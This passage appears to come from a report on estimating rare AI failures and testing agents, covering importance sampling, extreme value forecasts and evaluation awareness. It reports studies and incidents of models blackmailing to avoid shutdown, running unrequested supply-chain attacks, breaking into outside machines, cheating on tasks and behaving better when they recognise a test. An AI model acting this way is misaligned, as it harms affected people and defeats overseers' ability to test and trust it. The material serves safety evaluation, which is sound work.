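The ideal proposal would produce only the target's harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues approximated it using activation steering, which adjusts the target's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they look less like the ones the target would give, so the weights vary more. To limit this variation, the researchers either blended the steered model's word probabilities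 with the original's or had the steered model write the opening of an answer and the original finish it. With the second method, only the opening affects the weight. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the settings.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, with 20 harmless questions for each, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

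The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to be reliable for the rarest behaviour. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. For one question, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer about five times in a trillion, a rate too low to check with any practical amount of ordinary sampling.

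### Splitting a long task into stages

Importance sampling becomes harder as the output gets longer, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a proposal makes each of the office agent's steps just 5% more probable than the target does, a 400-step run has a weight of about one in 300 million. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

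An older method, multilevel splitting, avoids these weights. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to estimate how often random changes to an input make a neural network fail:

1. Draw many inputs at random and score how close each one comes to causing a failure.
2. Choose a score that a fair share of them reach, such as a tenth, and discard the rest.
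3. Copy the remaining inputs and vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes the score below that level.
4. Raise the level and repeat until it corresponds to an actual failure.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each level.

If there are nine levels and a tenth of the inputs that reach each level pass it, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion, yet a modest sample is enough to estimate the share that passes each level.

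The office firm could apply the idea to runs of its agent. Suppose the agent drafts an unrequested message to an outsider in one run in 50. In one in 40 of those runs, it attaches a confidential file, and the monitor lets one in 50 of those messages through. The probability of a leak is then one in 100,000 per run, which is the firm's limit for a package. The firm could start 1,000 runs, save the 20 or so in which the agent drafts such a message, and continue each from that point 50 times. If it did the same with the runs in which the agent attaches a file, it would need about 3,000 partial runs. At best, the error in the estimate would be about 37%, and ordinary testing would need about 700,000 full runs to match that. The real error would be larger, because runs copied from the same saved point tend to turn out alike.

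Splitting finds only failures that pass through the chosen stages. In this example, it would not count any run in which the agent deletes the wrong folder. The firm would need separate stages for that failure.

### When the wording changes

An accurate estimate for one wording of a question may not hold when someone else words it differently. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst rewrite.

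Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because some estimates are too high by chance. The researchers therefore took 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 questions, in the original wording and in the worst rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

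Wu and Hilton (2024) had already treated the input as the source of chance in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of text to small models that always gave the same answer to the same input, to estimate how often a particular word or word fragment would be the top-ranked output. To measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

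Some of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the rare output. Testers can use any search for failing inputs to estimate how often failures will occur this way if they can calculate how much more often the search produces each input than ordinary use does. They usually can't calculate this for the searches for failing conditions described earlier.

Their other methods used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One method split each activation into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real samples into over 4 billion artificial ones. This works well if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton point out that it fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. For example, if a model contained a scrambling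 function that is practically impossible to reverse, a tester couldn't find an input that produces a given output but could still work out how often that output occurs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that comparison. Wu and Hilton used a scoring rule that could not handle an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs because its search had found no examples of them.

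Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombined activations, which tended to be too high, but they varied more from one output to another. Recombining activations scored better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. A firm checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer that method, since a false alarm would lead to some extra investigation, while the firm might stop looking after an estimate of zero.

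### Forecasting a whole deployment

Wu and Hilton could write down the exact distribution of their inputs. A developer usually has only a sample of the queries that people will send, and the most dangerous queries are probably missing from it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the sample. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour, and forecast three kinds of risk:

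- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the *n* queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, and their case for it rests on an analogy with how language models improve during training. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Under the Gumbel pattern, if *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ, then high scores fall close to a straight line:

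ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Under this fit, one query in *n* exceeds a score of −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

To illustrate the calculation with two points, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. The line through these points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4.

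| Rarity of the query | −ln *p* | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75. The probability *p* therefore rises by a smaller factor each time and never exceeds 100%. If it kept rising tenfold with each step, as it did between the measured points, it would reach 100% at one query in a million.

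The same line gives the other two risks. About one query in 6.6 million would cause a failure at least a tenth of the time. Over 100,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% would together have roughly a 40% chance of causing at least one failure, although the worst query would probably cause one only about 2% of the time. A firm that looked only for queries that reliably break the model would miss most of this risk.

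### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain the answer. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic developed them from. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model. It uses the mean and spread of all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the tail.

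| Forecast | Mean log error, extreme value method | Mean log error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means that a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The mean error of 1.7 for worst-query risk is therefore a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 72% and the mean of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Larger test sets improved the extreme value forecasts but barely improved the log-normal ones.

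The direction of the errors also matters, because underestimating risk makes a model look safer than it is. The log-normal method underestimated worst-query risk in 72% of forecasts. The extreme value method did so in 34%, so most of its errors were overestimates.

To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word within it, but a model can give the same information in many other sentences. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting any that contained the key word. The mean log error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test set gave an error of 0.47. The forecasts in this smaller test probably looked better than the earlier ones partly because they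 covered at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were larger.

Another experiment concerned harmful choices an AI agent might make: seeking power, avoiding being shut down or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might give a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under those instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. When the researchers averaged over random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The model never acted on its answers, so the office firm could not rely on these results for an agent with access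 to its files.

Forecasts can also help testers decide where to focus their effort. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed budget who could generate more attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Across 223 combinations of costs and budgets, choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When one choice was more than 100 times better than the other, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The gain is modest, but it requires only a few hundred queries from each model.

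### When the most dangerous queries are missing

The line can't predict a kind of query that the test set doesn't contain. In the worked example, suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language the testers left out, and each of these queries succeeds 30% of the time. A test set of 1,000 queries drawn from real use has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten, so its worst query will have a success rate of about 0.3, compared with the forecast of 0.021.

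Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can be too low on real conversations. They took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were labeled toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

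A forecast of how often rare failures will occur can be wrong for several reasons. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. If the true tail curves away from the fitted line, the forecast can err in either direction. If the test set is missing a rare kind of query, the forecast will be too low, and a larger test set helps only if it is large enough to include that kind.

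Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make forecasts about it more accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only adjustments that would lower a query's risk, since a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. A gentler version of the training typically reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.3. The training inputs presumably have to include the rare kinds of query, so the method would not help with a kind that nobody has collected.

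These follow-ups leave the largest current models untested. Jones and colleagues used Claude models from 2024, and the 2026 experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Noticing when an estimate is wrong

The forecast assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. The firm can check this after launch by scoring a random sample of real queries in the same way. In the worked example, one query in 10,000 should exceed an elicitation probability of 0.0056. If the forecast is right, a sample of 10,000 real queries has a 2% chance of containing four or more above that level, so finding that many would be evidence against the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability throughout a deployment, so that a developer can see a model approaching dangerous behaviour before it occurs. The check is less useful against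 attackers, who can change their queries once they find something that works.

The forecast also depends heavily on just ten values, so the slope of the line is uncertain by roughly a third. In the worked example, the forecast for one query in 100,000 is 0.021, but this uncertainty alone gives it a 95% range of about 0.004 to 0.07. The firm can estimate this uncertainty by resampling its test queries, as it did with its scenarios, and refitting the line each time. It can also use a random 100 of its 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst value among all 1,000, then compare the forecast with the real value. If the highest scores bend away from the line on a graph, the firm should not extend the line far.

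Repeated sampling adds another error, because the queries with the highest estimated probabilities got there partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. If the firm samples each one 100 times, about 80 queries will show three or more failures, and the highest will probably show five or six. The line would then predict queries with even higher probabilities, though none exist. The firm can avoid this by sampling new answers to the top ten queries and using only the new results. If the new estimates are much lower, the first ones were mostly due to chance.

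Mistakes by the judge affect every method here. If the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, even a safe query will seem to have an elicitation probability of 0.001. Many unrelated queries with nearly the same low probability suggest this error.

In importance sampling, one false alarm can distort the estimate much more. The proposal in the earlier example produces 400 harmless answers out of 500, with an average weight of 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of average weight, that adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before using the result.

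A proposal that never produces some of the target's harmful answers causes the opposite error. Suppose the firm steers its agent towards sending risky e-mails, and the agent never deletes the wrong folder in any of the tests. The estimate will then be too low, even if the weights look normal. The firm can check for this by averaging the weights of all the answers, including the harmless ones. The average should be about 1, and a much lower one means the proposal is missing much of what the target does. But missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would change the average by only 0.0001, so the firm should also try a proposal built differently and check whether the estimates agree.

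Many firms could not use importance sampling. It requires the probability of each answer under the target model, and Angell and colleagues' way of building a proposal also requires access to the model's internal workings. A customer who reaches a model only through a supplier's service may have neither. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may need less access, because the model's probabilities cancel out of the final weights. The method repeatedly cuts an answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and uses a rule that favours the rare behaviour to decide whether to keep the change. Dorman and colleagues tried this on a very small model that writes children's stories, and measured how often its text was unusually hard to read. The office firm would still need a service that lets it supply part of an answer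 and ask the model to continue. If its supplier doesn't offer that, the firm can ask the supplier to produce the estimates, or sample its own riskiest tasks many times and accept a less precise estimate.

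## Checking that test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

The office firm's extreme tests put its agent in conditions that most employees will never create, and the agent may behave differently there for reasons unrelated to the safety measure. A test may be so contrived that the agent has no acceptable way to finish its task. It may also contain signs that it is a test, such as invented company names or implausible tool results. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how the model behaves.

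Either problem can cause two kinds of error. A false alarm here is a real failure in the test that would not occur in use, not a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags. False reassurance is a clean test result for an agent that would fail in use. A false alarm might lead the firm to pay staff to approve thousands of harmless actions, while false reassurance might lead it to drop an approval step that was preventing leaks.

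How much a clean result should reassure managers depends on how likely the test is to catch a bad agent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about current assessments of AI models. Suppose managers think there is a 10% chance that the agent would leak files given the opportunity. If the test would catch such an agent 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the agent usually recognises the test and behaves well, and the test would therefore catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%.

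### The dispute over blackmail

The most disputed contrived test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which covered 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managed an invented company's e-mail. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. They also indicated that the other decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if a judge model classified it as an attempt and a text search found the right e-mail address and threatening words.

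With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers took the similar results across developers as a sign of a fundamental risk in AI agents. But they acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They wrote that real deployments usually offer other options, so a model would be more likely to raise the problem with users or find another way forward.

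Critics think this caveat undermines more of the study than the researchers admit. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to know whether a chimpanzee called Nim could produce language spontaneously, but they had to interact with him to get any signs. According to the paper, AI researchers similarly write a story that leads towards a harmful act, then call it scheming when the model follows the story.

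The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist mainly objected that researchers had not shown how the test related to real harm, and was less troubled by its lack of realism. To show this, researchers would have to name a situation that could occur and show that the model would then receive messages like those in the test, respond in the same way, and do damage by responding. Nostalgebraist found the blackmail scenario so intricate that it was unclear what real situation it represented.

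Supporters of the study gave two main replies. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi relays the view that Anthropic would not want Claude to blackmail anyone even in such a situation. Another member of Anthropic's team described the work as one step in a search for the most realistic setting in which models still misbehave, somewhere between fictional scenarios that produce misbehaviour and realistic ones that do not. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends this kind of test and proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards extreme action, so that researchers can compare contrived prompts with ones that businesses write.

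How the researchers found the scenario also affects what its rates mean. Lynch said that they had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to resort to blackmail, according to a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. Claude's 96% therefore came from a deliberate search for a high rate. But the researchers had not tuned the prompts on the other companies' models, so their rates of around 80% are better evidence that the weakness is widespread. None of the rates indicates how often blackmail would occur in ordinary work, because nobody knows how often an agent would face similar conditions.

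A contrived scenario can still help developers study and repair a weakness. Anthropic later used the blackmail scenario to investigate why its Claude 4 models behaved this way, and tried further training on documents including fictional stories and discussions of Claude's character.

### A simulated attack and real ones

A later test more closely resembled real events. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its testing of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the limits of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3%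 of runs.

The comparison between the models is more informative than either rate, because both faced the same artificial conditions. Its precision depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs per model, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, and the 95% ranges for the attack rates would be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. Differences in evaluation awareness could distort the comparison. If Astra recognised the simulation more often than Sol and treated the targets as harmless props, the gap between the models would be smaller in use. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers, so the 29.2% does not apply to Astra with those filters.

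Several incidents in 2026 show that models do attack real systems outside their assigned targets. One was the Hugging Face incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes four others, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its models attacked real organisations. All four occurred during cybersecurity exercises in which the models were supposed to break into prepared computers. The test environments gave the models internet access by mistake, although their instructions said they had none. In the attack most similar to AISI's simulation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

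In another case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and made the task impossible. It tried to leave the exercise eight times but could not. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and viewed someone's personal information. In its written reasoning, the model considered in only 1% of passages that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. Answers given after the event are weak evidence of what guided the model, but they are consistent with its reasoning during the attack.

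These incidents confirm that such attacks also happen outside simulations. We can't use them to check AISI's rates, because we would need to know how many similar runs ended without an attack. They also provide little evidence about an agent that sorts office documents, since the models in all these cases had been told to attack something. The Opus 4.6 case shows that a model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can cause harm, because the model may be less careful with a real system it takes for part of the test.

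### How testers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to give a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Testers can also search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks that it is in a test. A broader measure counts "metagaming", OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how someone might grade or supervise the work, whether or not the model decides that it is in a test.

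Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used all three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Source of the transcripts | A separate model classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned a test of alignment | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
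| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The three measures give very different results for the same tests. A model that can identify almost every scheming test when asked may not do so unprompted, so 99.99% probably overstates how often recognition affects behaviour. Counting remarks probably understates it, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

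The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues used the first measure to score nine models on 1,000 transcripts. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and people scored 0.81. All the models guessed "test" too often. Common clues included artificial web pages and the formatting of the task.

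Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on a training run from the development of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. During the run, the share of answers in alignment tests whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the training had not included alignment tests, and that the share mentioning alignment tests stayed at zero in tests of ability. Metagaming rose in both kinds of test. The increase therefore seems to have come from training the model to score well on difficult tasks in general.

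Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost no measured awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In December, OpenAI stated in *How we measure alignment* that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool results, artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles. New models may therefore easily recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous generation. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report, covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

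### Awareness can make results better or worse

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. These figures show only a correlation, but Apollo Research and OpenAI also found a causal effect. They had trained o3 and o4-mini to stop acting covertly, and the rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, recognising the test was one cause of the lower rates, so part of the improvement may not carry over to use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) adds that removing the awareness led to more covert actions and inserting it led to fewer.

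OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern in a different test. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

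How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain much of the gap. The test measured whether they would respect a genuine warning, but some inferred that it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, which would make ignoring the warning correct. Models that inferred the right purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that inferred the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions to test this explanation. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially and stating the wrong one lowered it.

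The test tasks only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real work, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rates.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a task that tempted it to cheat. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hinted at the purpose of the test, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's neutral statement did not. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Peralice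 spent only a couple of days on these tests and calls the findings tentative.

### Tests built from real usage

Testers can avoid many of the telltale signs by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with one OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A judge model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The researchers used the counts as forecasts and compared them with the new model's behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

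GPT-5.2 showed almost the same awareness in these simulated conversations as in real ones. The separate model classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction correctly in seven.

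The method was less impressive when little had changed from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real software environments caused most of the largest errors.

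Such differences are harder to avoid when testing agents, because the result of each action depends on files and services outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs in tasks taken from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. They measured realism by showing a model one real and one simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. At first, the judging model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool outputs and read-only versions of online services.

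A score near 50% shows only that this judge could not tell the difference. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws, and a newer model may notice more. The office firm should repeat the check with the strongest model it can get whenever it changes its agent. Petri's filter for implausible messages also helps, but a message can be plausible on its own and still contradict an earlier one.

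Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Real usage contains few extreme conditions, however, so even a sample of a million conversations will usually miss the rarest failures. To test these conditions, the office firm could take a real task and change only the factors it is studying, for example by adding six tool errors copied from its own logs. Anthropic has done something similar by basing test scenarios on real internal transcripts.

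### Replayed incidents and longer conversations

A test that recreates a recorded incident is harder to dismiss as contrived, because its conditions have already occurred. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the company's worst training tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. They then put this model in a replica of the Hugging Face incident's conditions, and it resorted to hacking there too.

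On tasks without grades or benchmarks, the model behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grading program. A replay can therefore predict behaviour well in one setting and badly in another. It would be wrong to conclude from the replica that this model would hack in every kind of work, or from a clean result on the ungraded tasks that it would behave well on the graded ones.

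OpenAI has also tested its monitoring programs on recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard. Recorded incidents avoid part of the realism problem, because the monitor reads a transcript of real events. But developers may have tuned the monitor on the same records, and reports of a famous incident may be in a newer model's training data. The firm should keep some incidents out of development and change names and other recognisable details before replaying them.

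Many tests are also unrealistically short. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests that include simulated conversations of many turns. As in Petri, an AI model plays the user, and the model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. In Anthropic's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner, through questions that may each look harmless alone. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic also wants developers to count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses every question about suicide could get a perfect score and still fail people who need help.

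Under the "at any point" rule, longer conversations have higher failure rates even if the model does not get worse, because each answer is another chance to fail. Testers should therefore report conversation length along with the failure rate.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) summarises a study in which the network company Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with adaptive attacks over several turns. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with the longer attacks, so the single-prompt result was falsely reassuring. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly on single prompts but had the lowest success rate in the longer conversations, about 8%. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but that would not explain why some models did better in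 the longer test.

### Judging one extreme result

Suppose that, under Package B, the office agent e-mails a confidential draft to an outsider in 12 of 40 runs of one extreme task. The task takes 350 steps, contains nine tool errors and gives the agent no way to ask for help. The firm could judge this result as follows:

1. **Confirm the failure.** People read the 12 transcripts, apply the written failure rule, and decide whether the agent made a mistake or knowingly broke a restriction. Anthropic recommends making this distinction because the two problems need different safeguards. A check on e-mail addresses might prevent a mix-up but would not stop an agent that looks for another way to send the file.
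2. **Describe the path to harm.** The firm names the real situation that the test represents and checks that the agent would receive similar messages there. If nobody can name one, the result shows what the agent is capable of, but the 30% failure rate should not be used in any forecast.
3. **Restore the missing options.** The firm reruns the task with a button that lets the agent stop and ask an employee. Suppose the failures fall from 12 in 40 to three in 40. Most of the original rate then came from the lack of alternatives.
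4. **Check for recognition.** A separate model tries to tell the test runs from real ones. The firm also runs the task with the correct purpose stated, with a wrong purpose stated and with neither. If the failure rate changes a lot, the firm should make the test more realistic and, until then, report the whole range.
5. **Compare it with real work.** The firm finds the most similar tasks in its logs, runs the agent on copies of them, and scores the results with the same judge. If the agent fails far less often there, the firm looks for the condition that makes the difference.
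6. **Estimate the damage.** If 500 tasks a year resemble the test and the agent fails on 7.5% of them, the firm can expect about 38 failures a year. With only three failures in 40 runs, the 95% range is about 13 to 100. Even the low end exceeds the five failures a year that management could accept, so the firm should act although the first result was exaggerated.

If the agent had passed all 40 runs, the firm would also need to know whether the test can catch a bad agent. It could secretly instruct a copy of the agent to send out a confidential file whenever this seems likely to go unnoticed, then run the same test. If the copy passes most of the runs, the original agent's clean record is very weak evidence that it would behave well in use. An older version that has leaked files in real work would be an even better check, because nobody told it to leak them.

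## Choosing between safety measures when probabilities are disputed

The office firm has tested its three packages and must choose one for the coming year. Package A is the output filter, Package B adds the automated monitor, and Package C adds human approval of irreversible actions. The managers agree on how well each package works under given conditions, but they disagree about which conditions to expect. One expects employees to keep giving the agent short, routine tasks, while another expects them to give it long projects that involve many outside documents.

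The managers define four kinds of year from the two scenarios they found earlier. In a year of ordinary use, the agent rarely faces either scenario. In the other three, it often faces long tasks with tool errors, mostly untrusted text, or both together. For each package and each kind of year, the managers estimate a loss that combines harm and delay, in points worth $10,000 each. The figures are invented.

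| Package | Ordinary use | Long tasks with tool errors | Untrusted text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Package C loses 8 points in an ordinary year because employees spend time on approvals, but its loss barely rises in the worst year. No package is best in every column, so the managers need a rule for choosing.

### Four decision rules

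Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from package *a* in a year of kind *s*. Four common rules use the table in different ways:

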